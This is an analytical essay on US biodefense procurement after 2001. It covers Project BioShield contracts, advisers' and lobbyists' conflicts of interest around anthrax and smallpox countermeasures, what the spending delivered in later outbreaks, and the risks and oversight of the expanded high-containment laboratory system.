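The Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Project BioShield* describes the first step in buying countermeasures under the program. The Department of Homeland Security consulted 30 to 40 experts about an agent such as anthrax, and its secretary then decided whether to issue a material threat determination. BioShield money could not buy anything without this formal finding, but the finding did not rank the agent's risk against that of others or oblige the government to buy a countermeasure.

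HHS then estimated how an attack would affect public health and checked whether an effective countermeasure already existed. It also specified how many doses the country needed and how well they had to work. The secretaries of the two departments had to jointly recommend the purchase to the president, who had delegated approval to his budget director.

A stockpile requirement could rest on very little evidence. *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an 'Extraordinary Burden' on the U.S.'s Troubled Stockpile* (2021), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40,000 pages of documents, describes the origin of the requirement for 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine. Kenneth Bernard, who advised President George W. Bush on biodefense, recalled a meeting in the months after the 2001 attacks at which someone said he couldn't imagine terrorists attacking more than three cities at once. The group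 assumed that three big cities had about 25 million people and multiplied by three doses each. Bernard said they meant the number as a rough starting point, but it was still the government's goal in October 2010, when an executive of the company that made the vaccine revealed it to investors. Gregory Treverton, who later ran the National Intelligence Council, thought an attack on that scale was "straining credulity."

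Once HHS had a requirement, it could sign a contract for a fixed number of doses at a fixed price, up to eight years before delivery. Under the original law, it paid only when a usable product reached the Strategic National Stockpile. A company knew it would have a customer if its drug worked, but bore the loss if it failed. At the end of 2006, Congress allowed HHS to pay up to half the price earlier, as companies passed agreed milestones. Four of the first eight solicitations went to a chosen company without open competition. By 2014, HHS had committed about $3.3 billion under this purchase guarantee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

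Medicines expire, so a single decision to stockpile one could produce orders for many years. HHS had to buy 29 million doses of anthrax vaccine to keep at least 10 million in stock from 2006 to 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). In 2008 HHS stopped using BioShield money for the vaccine and began paying from the stockpile's ordinary budget, which also had to cover every other threat. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) warned that more than $100 million worth of vaccine a year could expire unused. GAO proposed that the armed forces, which vaccinate many of their troops, use the older doses first, and HHS and the Defense Department later set up a shared stockpile.

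An adviser could affect this process without discussing a contract, by persuading officials that a particular form of a disease was a separate threat that existing drugs would not stop.

### Richard Danzig and raxibacumab

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, spent years warning officials about anthrax that resists common antibiotics. He was also a director of Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company that sold the government $334 million of raxibacumab, an anthrax antitoxin. An antitoxin neutralizes toxin already in the patient's body, so it might help when antibiotics fail or come too late. *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm* (Willman, 2013), a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes how Danzig's two roles overlapped.

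| Date | Human Genome Sciences | Danzig's advice and government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | Danzig joins the board | |
| Late 2001 to 2002 | The company starts testing an antitoxin, with Danzig's encouragement | Danzig begins Pentagon-funded seminars for officials on anthrax and other threats |
| March to May 2003 | The company announces raxibacumab, and its chief executive tells Congress it needs a federal commitment to go on | |
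| August 2003 | | Danzig's report for the Pentagon urges "great priority" for a drug against resistant anthrax |
| October 2003 | | Danzig co-hosts a two-day seminar for dozens of senior policymakers |
| December 2003 | | HHS asks companies about antibody treatments for anthrax |
| 2004 | | Homeland Security declares anthrax a material threat |
| June 2006 | HHS orders 20,000 doses | |
| September 2006 | | Homeland Security adds multidrug-resistant anthrax to its list |
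| 2009 | HHS orders 45,000 more doses | Danzig warns of resistant strains in another Pentagon-funded report |
| August 2012 | GlaxoSmithKline buys the company for $3.6 billion, and Danzig leaves the board | |

Over 11 years, Danzig collected at least $1,054,255, or about $95,000 a year, in director's fees and by cashing in company stock and options. Nearly half of it came from the options, so his pay depended partly on the share price. Raxibacumab was the first product the company sold, and in 2013 the US government was still its only buyer, paying an average of about $5,100 a dose. Danzig had also bought 3,000 shares with $45,955 of his own money in 2002. He said that a director ought to have something at stake and that he had made no profit on the shares.

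Danzig disclosed the directorship, but often not to the people he was advising. He listed it on the confidential forms that government advisers file every year, which do not cover pay. Willman found seven papers on bioterrorism that Danzig had written since 2001, and only the 2003 report mentioned the company. In a footnote to that report, Danzig wrote that he had encouraged the company's work on an antitoxin, that he did not think any financial interest had distorted his views, and that readers would want to decide for themselves.

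At least six officials who had dealt with Danzig told Willman they had not known, while another said Danzig had told him at their first meeting. John Vitko, a senior Homeland Security official who sat with Danzig on a panel that assessed the country's biodefense needs, did not know either, though he had read the 2003 report. Philip Russell, a biodefense official in the Bush administration who had attended the seminars, called it a "horrible conflict of interest."

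Danzig said he had acted properly, and that he had decided not to get involved in selling the drug and to comment on the subject only "as a policy matter, not as a particular procurement." He also said he would have told officials about his position if he had thought it might cause them to discount his views. But it was up to the officials to decide whether to discount his views, and they could not do that without knowing about the company.

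In 2003 Danzig urged the government to stockpile a drug against resistant anthrax "as soon as possible," even if it was expensive and in limited supply. He noted in a footnote that other companies could supply an antitoxin, and HHS did buy a similar treatment from a second company, Cangene. But with so few possible sellers, advice to buy this type of drug was close to advice to buy his company's. Federal law bars government consultants from giving advice that affects their own finances or those of a company they help to direct. Willman cited this law but did not report that any authority had found that Danzig had broken it.

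### How easy would resistant anthrax be to make?

In his 2003 report, Danzig called developing an antibiotic-resistant strain "quite easy" and suggested that even a novice terrorist could do it. He argued that high school biology students understand that such strains can be developed, but that doesn't mean they could develop one.

Several biodefense scientists told Willman that making antibiotic-resistant anthrax would not be easy. Paul Keim, an anthrax expert and geneticist at Northern Arizona University, thought it was beyond even someone with graduate training. His research suggested that making anthrax resistant would usually also make it less stable and less virulent, typically so much that it no longer killed. Willman reported that American intelligence agencies had never established that any country or terrorist group had made such a weapon, and the anthrax in the 2001 letters was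 not resistant to common antibiotics.

Danzig conceded in a footnote that a resistant strain might lose virulence. This weakens his claim considerably, because the danger comes from a strain that is both resistant and still deadly, and "quite easy" described only the resistance. Keim's objection is also limited, because he described what typically happens, and a skilled team with enough time might do better. Vitko defended the government's interest in resistant strains as a "forward-looking" concern with how the threat could evolve. That is a fair reason to study a countermeasure, but it doesn't support the claim that a beginner could make the strain.

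Danzig also argued that an antitoxin could help patients with ordinary anthrax if doctors recognized the illness too late for antibiotics alone. The FDA approved raxibacumab in December 2012 after its advisers judged it "reasonably likely" to work in people. The evidence came from animal tests, because infecting volunteers with anthrax would be unethical, and none of the tests used an antibiotic-resistant strain.

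### Did Danzig's advice change what the government bought?

There is good evidence that Danzig influenced officials' thinking. Russell said the seminars of 2002 and 2003 had built support for stockpiling biodefense drugs and "created a consensus in the thinking about the threat." Vitko said he often turned to Danzig for advice, and Homeland Security declared anthrax a material threat in 2004 on the advice of Vitko and his staff. William Haseltine, who had run Human Genome Sciences, said resistant anthrax was a key factor in selling the company's drug. He said the government had "an empty box" where it should have had a treatment, and that the company filled it.

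It is much less clear that Danzig changed the purchase. The anthrax letters had made a material threat determination for anthrax very likely even without him. HHS chose raxibacumab after inviting proposals from any company, and his own company was asking Congress for a commitment before his report came out. The separate determination for resistant anthrax came three months after the first contract, in a month when nine determinations were issued. It cannot have triggered that order, though it may have helped justify the second one in 2009. Without Danzig, the government might have bought less of the drug or bought it later, but the evidence does not show that it would have.

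Nothing in Willman's account suggests that Danzig doubted his own warnings. He had long been interested in biological warfare, and he attributed his worry about resistant strains to people with more technical skill. One of them, Robert Kadlec, then an adviser on bioterrorism in the Bush White House, confirmed that he and others had been concerned. The evidence establishes that Danzig gained and that his disclosure was inadequate. It shows that he influenced opinion but not that he influenced a particular contract, and it does not support a charge of bad faith.

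### Emergent, VaxGen and the $877 million contract

Emergent BioSolutions began in 1998 as BioPort, which paid the state of Michigan $25 million for an old factory and the license to make the country's only approved anthrax vaccine, later called BioThrax. Problems with this vaccine supposedly gave Bruce Ivins his motive for the 2001 anthrax letters. The company's only customer was the Defense Department. After the letters, officials wanted a more modern vaccine for civilians, and in November 2004 HHS gave VaxGen, a small California company, the first and largest BioShield contract. The contract paid $877.5 million for 75 million doses, or $11.70 a dose.

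Emergent's managers thought the contract threatened the company's existence. From 2004 to June 2007, Emergent paid 52 lobbyists $5.29 million, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarized in CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007). The lobbyists included two former aides to Vice President Dick Cheney and a former senior HHS official. They told Congress and the administration that the country had no vaccine stockpile for civilians, that VaxGen had not proved it could supply one, and that Emergent might stop production if the government did not buy its vaccine for civilians. The newspaper also reported that Emergent and its allies ridiculed VaxGen and attacked the competence or motives of officials who supported it.

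The lobbyists were right about VaxGen's record. The company had never brought a drug or vaccine to market. Nasdaq had delisted it over accounting irregularities, and its AIDS vaccine had failed completely, as Michaels recounted on *The Pump Handle*, a public health blog.

GAO found that HHS had signed the contract far too early. VaxGen had not finished testing whether its vaccine remained stable in storage, and it was at least a year from completing the trials to determine the right dose. The contract still required the first 25 million doses within two years. Industry experts told GAO that even a large manufacturer would have found this schedule unrealistic, and VaxGen never had more than 120 employees. Several key people, including its chief scientist, left during the work.

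VaxGen put its chance of success at 10 to 15 percent, while one HHS official put it at 80 to 90 percent. The company signed the contract anyway, hoping that HHS would be flexible about deadlines. GAO did not report whether VaxGen had told HHS its estimate before signing. If it had not, the gap between what VaxGen privately believed and what it publicly committed to was larger than any the evidence shows for Danzig.

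In spring 2005 VaxGen discovered that an additive meant to strengthen the vaccine actually weakened it. HHS gave the company two more years to begin deliveries, but in November 2006 the FDA blocked its next human trial because the data did not show that the vaccine was stable enough. VaxGen missed the deadline to start the trial, and HHS canceled the contract on December 19. HHS called the failure "not excusable" in a letter quoted in CBS News' *U.S. Scraps $877M Anthrax Vaccine Contract*. VaxGen had spent about $175 million of its own money, according to *Bush Administration cancels anthrax vaccine contract*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists.

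VaxGen was only partly to blame for this. Seven months after HHS awarded the contract, the FDA published draft guidance on the emergency use of unapproved products, which seemed to require much more testing than anyone had planned. HHS also bought 10 million doses of BioThrax in 2005 and 2006 as a "stopgap," at $24.27 each, more than twice VaxGen's price. In January 2006 the FDA told VaxGen that the government would use the company's unlicensed vaccine in an emergency only after the BioThrax had run out. VaxGen concluded that its product now had to meet a higher standard.

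Emergent's lobbying may therefore have hurt VaxGen both by weakening its political support and by helping to put a rival product in the stockpile first. Noreen Hynes, who ran the HHS office in charge of BioShield drugs, told the *Los Angeles Times* that she had asked to pay VaxGen part of the money early, as the law allowed, and that officials "at the highest level" had refused. Russell believed VaxGen would probably have solved its problems with a little more time, and that politics had driven the cancellation. HHS blamed the cancellation on VaxGen's poor performance. Emergent said its lobbying had "ultimately served the national interest" because without it there might have been no civilian vaccine.

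Russell knew the project well, but he had backed VaxGen while in office. Michaels reported that competitors suspected Russell of helping the company win the contract, which he denied. Industry experts consulted by GAO thought a vaccine at that stage was generally five to eight years from completion and had about a 30 percent chance of success. The government therefore probably would not have got the vaccine even if it had waited longer. Lobbying may have removed a real chance of a cheaper and better product, but VaxGen's technical failures are enough to explain the cancellation.

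### How Emergent kept its share of the stockpile

After VaxGen failed, Emergent had no competitor with a licensed anthrax vaccine. In 2011 the government agreed to buy up to 44.75 million more doses over five years for as much as $1.25 billion (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*). The New York Times calculated that from 2010 through 2018 the vaccine accounted for more than 40 percent of a stockpile budget that averaged $560 million a year, which comes to at least $2 billion in total. The newspaper also described this share as "nearly half." Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (2021) changed this to "more than half" in one place, which the figures do not support.

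The price of the anthrax vaccine rose from an average of about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to about $28 in 2010 and $30 in 2021, nearly sixfold after inflation. Emergent's gross profit margin on the vaccine was about 75 percent over 15 years. Ali Khan, who until 2014 ran the office that managed the stockpile, said, "We overpaid." Emergent replied that nobody could protect people from anthrax "for less than the cost of a latte," and that the vaccine and its factory had needed large, overdue investments when it bought them.

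The medical case for so much vaccine was weak. In 2007 the consulting firm I.E.M., working for health officials, estimated that giving people antibiotics immediately after a large outdoor attack would reduce serious illnesses by more than 80 percent, and that adding the vaccine would reduce them by only another 4 percent. I.E.M. updated the analysis until 2016, with similar results. Emergent answered that this was only part of the research and that officials also considered other factors. One such factor might be the antibiotic-resistant anthrax that Danzig warned about, against which a vaccine would matter more.

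In 2013 a team from HHS and Homeland Security began an analysis that concluded the country could prepare for a range of plausible attacks with a smaller supply of BioThrax, Emergent's anthrax vaccine. In 2015 the stockpile's managers recommended buying less of it and spending the savings on other needs. Emergent spent more than $4 million on lobbying that year and hired a half-dozen more lobbyists. A Senate committee encouraged the CDC to consider maintaining its planned purchases, and the government bought $300 million worth of the vaccine.

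In June 2016 the CDC tried again to reduce its order for anthrax vaccine, announcing that the next contract would cover about six million doses a year instead of nine million. Emergent's executives warned federal officials that the company might have to close factories and stop supplying some products. Richard Hatchett, a health official who took part in the calls, had misgivings but reasoned that when a product has only one maker and one buyer, the buyer needs the maker to survive. The government added about $100 million to its order, taking the money from an agency meant to develop new countermeasures. The stockpile already held enough vaccine for more than 10 million people. By December federal agencies had pledged further purchases of up to $1.1 billion, according to *U.S. federal agencies pledge up to $1.1B for Emergent Biosolutions' anthrax vaccine* (Fitzhugh, 2016).

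These two episodes are the best evidence of influence in either case, because officials had recommended or announced a smaller purchase and the government then bought more. Lobbying was probably not the only reason for the larger purchases. Members of Congress remembered the powder that had closed their offices, and Nicole Lurie, who led preparedness at HHS under President Barack Obama, said a Republican Congress was ready to accuse the administration of being soft on terrorism. Tom Cole, a Republican congressman who oversaw stockpile spending, had received $16,000 from Emergent's political action committee. He called the company's argument about keeping its production line open "absolutely appropriate."

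Emergent mostly influenced purchases. Fear of anthrax already existed, and the company had little need for new warnings to keep selling its existing product as long as nobody lowered the requirement for it. In 2011 its chief financial officer told investors that the head of the House Intelligence Committee would list his worries as "number one, anthrax; number two, anthrax; number three, anthrax." The intelligence agencies last mentioned anthrax in their public threat assessments in 2012, when they judged a mass attack with a biological weapon unlikely, but the large orders continued for years.

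Emergent was open about selling a vaccine, and the law made its lobbying expenses public. The government and Emergent withheld contract details, including the price per dose, although Emergent's executives gave investors some of this information. This made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the purchases were reasonable. Danzig's case was different because officials did not know that their adviser had an interest.

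There is some evidence that Emergent's public and private views differed on business matters, though not on the danger of anthrax. After VaxGen's collapse, Emergent bought its unfinished vaccine and in 2010 persuaded the government to keep paying for research on it. Emergent's chief financial officer twice expressed doubts about the product to investors and once said the work amounted to "throwing away money." The company had collected about $85 million by the time the government ended the contract in 2016. About a year after warning of hardship in the summer of 2016, Emergent spent some $200 million in cash on two other biodefense products. Rick Bright, who had been on the 2016 calls, said he and his colleagues felt used. Emergent denied that the acquisitions showed it had been better off than it claimed.

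### Robert Kadlec's work for Emergent

In 2017 Kadlec, the former Bush adviser who had shared Danzig's concern about resistant anthrax, took over the HHS office responsible for preparedness. He had previously worked for Emergent. He told The New York Times that the company paid him "several thousand dollars a month" in 2013 and 2014 to speak at conferences abroad. But *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by the Democratic majority's staff on the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reported larger payments, based on contracts that congressional investigators had obtained. Under those contracts, Emergent agreed to pay him $120,000 a year from 2012 through 2015, at least $360,000 in total, to advise on international biodefense and approach senior officials in Saudi Arabia and other countries.

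In office, Kadlec backed the transfer of the stockpile from the CDC to his own office and weakened the interagency group that had proposed buying less BioThrax. In 2019 HHS ordered $261 million of AV7909, Emergent's new and still unlicensed anthrax vaccine, and awarded the company a ten-year, $2 billion contract for smallpox vaccine. At the same time, HHS stopped funding two competing anthrax vaccines. Kadlec said he had made the final decision on AV7909.

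Kadlec gave two reasons for choosing Emergent's AV7909. It needed two doses instead of BioThrax's three, which would free money for other purposes, and it was further along in development than its rivals. The smaller number of doses was a good reason to replace BioThrax, but not to choose AV7909 over the two competing vaccines. Early research indicated that they also needed only two doses, and their makers were promising significant savings. AV7909's lead in development did favor it, although former health officials told The New York Times that it was just an improved version of BioThrax, while its rivals used more modern technology.

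The past payments to Kadlec and his power over the contracts are well documented. The House staff did not show that the payments had affected his decisions, or that he had concealed them when he took office. His concern about anthrax also predated his work for Emergent by years. But his power over the contracts after receiving those payments gave outsiders good reason to doubt his impartiality, especially since he said the cost of replacing anthrax vaccine kept him from buying masks and ventilators.

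The same House investigation found serious failures in Emergent's later work on COVID-19 vaccines. A further report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis blamed poor quality control for the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. In KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, a company spokesman said Emergent had been "forthcoming with the FDA." The findings are relevant to whether HHS chose a competent contractor, but they don't show whether the earlier warnings about anthrax were sincere.

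### SIGA and sponsored advocacy

In May 2011 HHS agreed to pay SIGA Technologies $433 million, or about $255 a dose, for 1.7 million doses of ST-246, an antiviral drug for smallpox that the FDA had not approved. The government already had enough smallpox vaccine for 300 million people, and Willman reported that the cost of the drug and the need for it were in dispute. The best argument for buying it was that doctors would want something to treat people who were already ill, since a vaccine mainly prevents smallpox. SIGA gained from the government's concern about smallpox, but the contract is not evidence that the company had created that concern, hidden an interest or doubted the threat.

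Companies could also pay others to make their case. SourceWatch's *Emergent BioSolutions*, a page on a wiki about public relations and lobbying, cites a 2005 article by Bob Evans in the *Daily Press* of Newport News, Virginia. Evans reported that BioPort had hired two public relations firms and begun sponsoring "public education seminars" and studies. He also wrote that a September 2002 report by "bioterrorism experts," which urged the government to buy millions of doses of the company's vaccine, had come from BioPort or its public relations agent. A wiki's summary of a newspaper article is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, this was a more serious failure of disclosure than Danzig's, because readers would have taken a sales pitch for independent advice.

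Research centers that depended on grants had a less direct interest. The people who designed Dark Winter, for example, did not sell vaccines, but a center devoted to biosecurity would find it harder to raise money if officials and foundations stopped worrying about biological attacks. That interest was fairly obvious from the centers' names. Senior officials cited the exercise, so the centers did have influence, but it is much harder to show that foundation money made their warnings more alarming. Dark Winter took place before the spending boom, and a foundation may fund people who already share its concerns.

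These centers and the contractors also sometimes wanted different things. In 2010 Tara O'Toole, one of Dark Winter's designers and then a Homeland Security official, told Congress that the country needed a newer and better anthrax vaccine than Emergent's. She says this brought her into conflict with the company, and she later described its people as "very vicious" toward anyone they thought disagreed with them.

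## What did the spending deliver, and did it create new dangers?

A purchase can be useful even if the people who argued for it stood to gain. The biodefense purchases are hard to judge because the large attack that officials were preparing for has not happened. But natural outbreaks have tested some of the products, and in a few cases the link to biodefense money is clear.

### Vaccines and drugs in later outbreaks

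Smallpox vaccine was the first big result. Fauci (2005), in *The NIH Biomedical Research Response to the Threat of Bioterrorism*, told Congress that the country had only 90,000 doses readily available in 2001 and more than 300 million by July 2005. He credited the increase to an aggressive buying program and research on how small a dose would still produce immunity. Dark Winter's organizers had put the 2001 supply at up to 12 million doses. The difference probably reflects which doses were considered ready to use.

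The traditional smallpox vaccine contains a live virus that can make people with weak immune systems or eczema seriously ill, so NIAID also supported a vaccine called MVA, whose virus multiplies poorly in human cells. By 2005, MVA had protected monkeys and mice from viruses similar to smallpox, and early trials had found it safe in volunteers.

MVA got its first large test in 2022, when mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world and infected about 30,000 people in the United States. The Danish company Bavarian Nordic had developed its version with American biodefense money, and the FDA had approved it for both diseases in 2019. Clinics gave more than a million doses, and studies found that two doses cut the risk of mpox by two-thirds to nine-tenths. The link to biodefense is very strong, because smallpox has been eradicated and hardly anyone except a government that fears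 an attack will pay for a vaccine against it.

It's less clear how much the vaccine did to end the outbreak. Cases began to fall in August, before most people at risk had received two doses, and many of them had already changed their behavior.

The stockpile performed badly. The government had let some 20 million doses expire while it waited for a longer-lasting version, and it had only about 2,400 usable doses when the outbreak began. Much of the rest was in Denmark, a lot of it as bulk vaccine not yet in vials. The FDA eventually let clinics stretch the supply by injecting a fifth of the normal dose into the skin.

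Doctors gave ST-246, the smallpox drug that HHS bought from SIGA, to thousands of mpox patients, but in two later randomized trials it healed sores no faster than a placebo. It might still work against smallpox, but the evidence for that comes from animals.

Biodefense spending also contributed a lot to Ebola treatments. The government considered Ebola one of the most dangerous potential weapons, and drug companies had little reason to work on a disease that mostly struck poor countries in rare outbreaks. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, about a third of the patients who received either of two antibody treatments died, compared with about half of those who received an older one. NIAID scientists had developed one of the two better treatments, and HHS had paid for much of the work on the other.

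These treatments came late, however. In 2005 Fauci told Congress about an experimental Ebola vaccine from NIAID that looked safe in early trials, but it never reached the market. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people from 2014 to 2016, and doctors had no licensed vaccine or drug when it began. The first Ebola vaccine the FDA approved came from a Canadian government laboratory, although American agencies helped pay for its development.

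Biodefense spending contributed much less directly to COVID-19 vaccines. NIAID scientists helped work out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and both the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines used that design. The Pentagon's research agency had also supported Moderna's early work on messenger RNA. But the spike design drew on research into a common childhood virus, and the NIAID center that worked on it began as an HIV vaccine center. Much of the basic work on messenger RNA was also unrelated to biodefense. Some of this research would surely have happened without the fear of bioterrorism, but nobody can say how much.

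### Laboratories, training and local preparedness

NIAID also paid for laboratories and training. By mid-2005 it had set up ten regional centers that did research and trained scientists. It was also funding two laboratories at biosafety level 4 and nine at level 3, with two more at level 3 to follow later that year. One of the level 4 laboratories is in Galveston, Texas, where university scientists later tested whether blood from people who had received Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine could neutralize the virus. The other is in Boston, where lawsuits and safety reviews delayed level 4 research for about a decade after the building was finished.

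Some of this capacity is now shrinking. The NIH workforce has fallen by about 20 percent since January 2025, according to CIDRAP, and in June 2025 officials idled a White House pandemic office that had opened two years earlier. The Spokesman-Review's *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) reported that the administration had stepped up arrests and public condemnation of federal scientists who study viruses, during one of the world's worst Ebola epidemics.

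The spending gave state and local health departments a network of laboratories that could test for likely biological weapons. Because the network had prepared for a smallpox attack, it already had a test for smallpox's relatives in May 2022 and could identify mpox within days of the first American case. It did much worse in February 2020, when the CDC sent it faulty COVID-19 tests, which delayed testing across the country by several weeks.

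There is little evidence on whether the spending helped hospitals. COVID-19 overwhelmed many of them, but federal money for hospital preparedness had already been falling for years, and nobody knows how they would have coped without that money. Programs that pay for drills and planning may save many lives, but their results are harder to count than vaccine doses.

### The smallpox vaccination campaign

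The biggest early failure was an attempt to use the new smallpox vaccine before any attack. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 troops and as many as 500,000 health workers, and then up to 10 million emergency workers. Leitenberg thinks Dark Winter helped persuade Vice President Dick Cheney and others in the administration to push for the plan.

The military vaccinated its troops, but by the end of October 2003 only about 38,000 civilians had volunteered, less than 8 percent of the first target. Health authorities received 822 reports of adverse events among these volunteers and classified 100 as serious, including 21 cases of heart inflammation and three deaths. A report doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the illness, but doctors had not expected the heart problems. At the same rate, vaccinating 10 million people would have produced about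 26,000 serious reports.

The case for accepting the smallpox vaccine's risks depended on how likely an attack was. The administration feared that Iraq had the smallpox virus, but it never found any there. In September 2003, months after American teams began searching the country, Cheney was still suggesting that Iraq had worked with smallpox. Many hospitals and nurses had judged the threat too uncertain to justify a vaccine with known side effects. They also worried about compensation for anyone the vaccine harmed, which Congress did not provide until April 2003, three months after vaccinations began.

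There was still a good argument for a limited campaign, because even 38,000 vaccinated doctors and nurses would have been useful for treating the first patients and vaccinating everyone else. But the government had set a far larger goal without giving the volunteers a convincing account of the threat.

### BioWatch

BioWatch, the network of air samplers, began operating in 2003 and spread to more than 30 cities. Workers collected the samplers' filters, and laboratories tested them for the DNA of a few dangerous agents. By the end of 2014 the system had produced 149 positive results, none of which came from an attack.

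Critics called these false alarms. The Department of Homeland Security objected that the laboratories had usually detected real DNA from bacteria that live naturally in the environment or from their close relatives. Even if that was true, it did not help health officials decide whether to hand out antibiotics to a whole city.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that BioWatch would detect. The system produced about 12 positive results a year when there was no attack, so the chance that any one positive result came from an attack would be about 0.01 divided by 12, or one in 1,200. Officials would be right to wait for other evidence, such as sick patients, but BioWatch was meant to give warning before people fell ill.

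The government kept trying to upgrade BioWatch before it knew how well the existing system worked. Currie (2019), in *Biodefense*, testified for GAO that auditors had told the Department of Homeland Security in 2015 not to pursue upgrades until it had established what BioWatch could detect. The department agreed and described a series of tests, but continued to pursue upgrades.

### The stockpile in 2020

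When COVID-19 arrived, the Strategic National Stockpile had large supplies for anthrax and smallpox but very little protective equipment. It held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect medical staff, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. The government had handed out most of the stockpile's respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Anthrax vaccine alone took more than 40 percent of the stockpile's budget for years, which left little money for masks.

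Vaccines in the stockpile expire, so their contracts came up for renewal regularly, and the companies that made them lobbied for those contracts much harder than anyone lobbied for masks. As a result, pandemics got less attention, though the stockpile's managers had not set out to ignore them.

The government also had no good way to compare the two needs. Currie said that the Department of Homeland Security had a risk assessment for bioterrorism but that no similar process covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats together. A 2018 national strategy was supposed to fix this. On February 19, 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in the United States, GAO published *National Biodefense Strategy*, which found that officials were still unsure how agencies would make joint decisions, especially if one had to give up money to another.

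### More laboratories and more people with access

Leitenberg argued that biodefense had also made an attack more likely. He estimated that before 2001 perhaps several hundred scientists, in a few dozen laboratories at most, worked on what are now select agents. By August 2008, 399 institutions and 14,797 people had permission to work with them. The increase was clearly very large, though the earlier figure is an estimate because laboratories did not have to register simply for possessing these agents until Congress passed a law in 2002.

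The United States had 4,000 to 5,000 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in October 2007, of which 1,356 had permission to handle select agents. GAO said that year that no federal agency knew the total number of high-containment laboratories or whether the country needed them all. In 2009 a GAO official told Congress that having more researchers work with dangerous pathogens would "inevitably" increase the risk of an attack by one of those researchers.

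The risk behind this warning grows with the number of people who have access. If one in a million authorized people misused a pathogen each year, the chance of such a crime would be 0.05 percent a year with 500 people and about 1.5 percent with 14,797. That rate is hypothetical, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. Roughly 10,000 people have had access each year since 2003, or more than 200,000 person-years without another known attack. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out a rate above about one in 70,000, but a rate just below that limit would still produce an attack about every seven years.

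Security checks may have reduced the rate of insider misuse, but Bruce Ivins worked with anthrax for more than 20 years before the FBI accused him. An insider also has the dangerous strain, equipment and skill that al Qaeda and Aum lacked. Leitenberg cites Seth Carus's survey of twentieth-century cases, which found that criminals and terrorists preferred to get pathogens from laboratories and culture collections, and that insiders committed most of the thefts.

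In 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, there were 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with active security clearances for access, about 40 percent fewer of each than in 2008. Some of the decline may reflect changes to the list of agents. The number of people is still many times Leitenberg's estimate for the years before 2001.

He also worried about how other countries would react. A country that sees a rival studying dangerous pathogens may suspect it of preparing weapons. The number of national biodefense programs reportedly rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007, but some of that increase came before the American boom, and other governments had their own reasons to worry after September 11. American officials had also urged allies to do more, so some of the new programs were a response to American warnings rather than to American research.

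### Accidents and lost vials

In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory. The university did not report the infection until the following year, and the CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents. In 2014 dozens of CDC employees may have been exposed to live anthrax after colleagues failed to kill a sample properly. A year later the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax, labeled as dead, for more than a decade, and that nearly 200 laboratories had received it. Nobody is known to have fallen ill in either anthrax incident.

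Inventories were unreliable too. In June 2009 USAMRIID reported that it had found 9,202 vials that were not in its database, in 335 freezers and refrigerators. The database listed about 66,000 items, so roughly one vial in eight had been unlisted. CDC inspectors had not noticed the discrepancy the previous September, although the law had required a complete inventory since 2002. A thief could have taken an unlisted vial without leaving a gap in the records.

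Not every such failure resulted from the boom. In 2014 a government scientist found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a federal notice, select agents have turned up at unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003. Some of these samples were probably decades old, and the rules that came with the boom are one reason people now report them.

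The government has also been careless with equipment. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* describes a GAO investigation of 1,316 pieces of laboratory equipment that HHS and the Department of Agriculture sold from 2022 through 2025. Nine were subject to export controls, but the departments did not disclose this. Neither department had assessed whether a buyer might use the equipment for a weapon. GAO investigators using false identities, including that of a nonprofit organization, acquired four pieces that experts considered a biosecurity risk.

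### Did oversight keep up?

Oversight grew along with the laboratories. The 2002 law required laboratories to register, keep inventories, and get approval for transfers of select agents. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program conducted 196 inspections, denied 18 people access to select agents, and referred 14 security matters to the FBI. It received no reports of theft and nine reports of lost material. Eight of the reported losses were record-keeping errors, and the institution recovered the material in the other case.

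Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which led to illness or spread. This is reassuring, but 273 incidents are too few to rule out a small risk. The 95 percent upper limit on the chance of illness or spread is about 1.1 percent per incident, which would mean up to three such incidents in a year like 2024. The count also depends on laboratories reporting their own mistakes, which Texas A&M had failed to do.

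Scientists had resisted stricter rules after the FBI named Ivins. Five members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, warned against "regulatory responses so onerous as to cripple research." Gigi Gronvall, who worked at the University of Pittsburgh center that Tara O'Toole had run, argued that existing rules had already hindered public health. Leitenberg thought these fears were overblown. He pointed out that the stricter safety rules introduced at the Army's laboratories after Senate hearings in 1988 had done no known harm to research there, and that new security rules would affect only a tiny fraction of biologists.

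The better defense of the laboratories is that the country also needs them for natural outbreaks. Fauci made this argument in 2005, when H5N1 bird flu had killed more than 50 people in Asia and NIAID was already testing a vaccine against it. Scientists need high-containment laboratories to study tuberculosis and new coronaviruses. That justifies having such laboratories, but it doesn't show that the country needed thousands of them, or that so many people needed access to anthrax.

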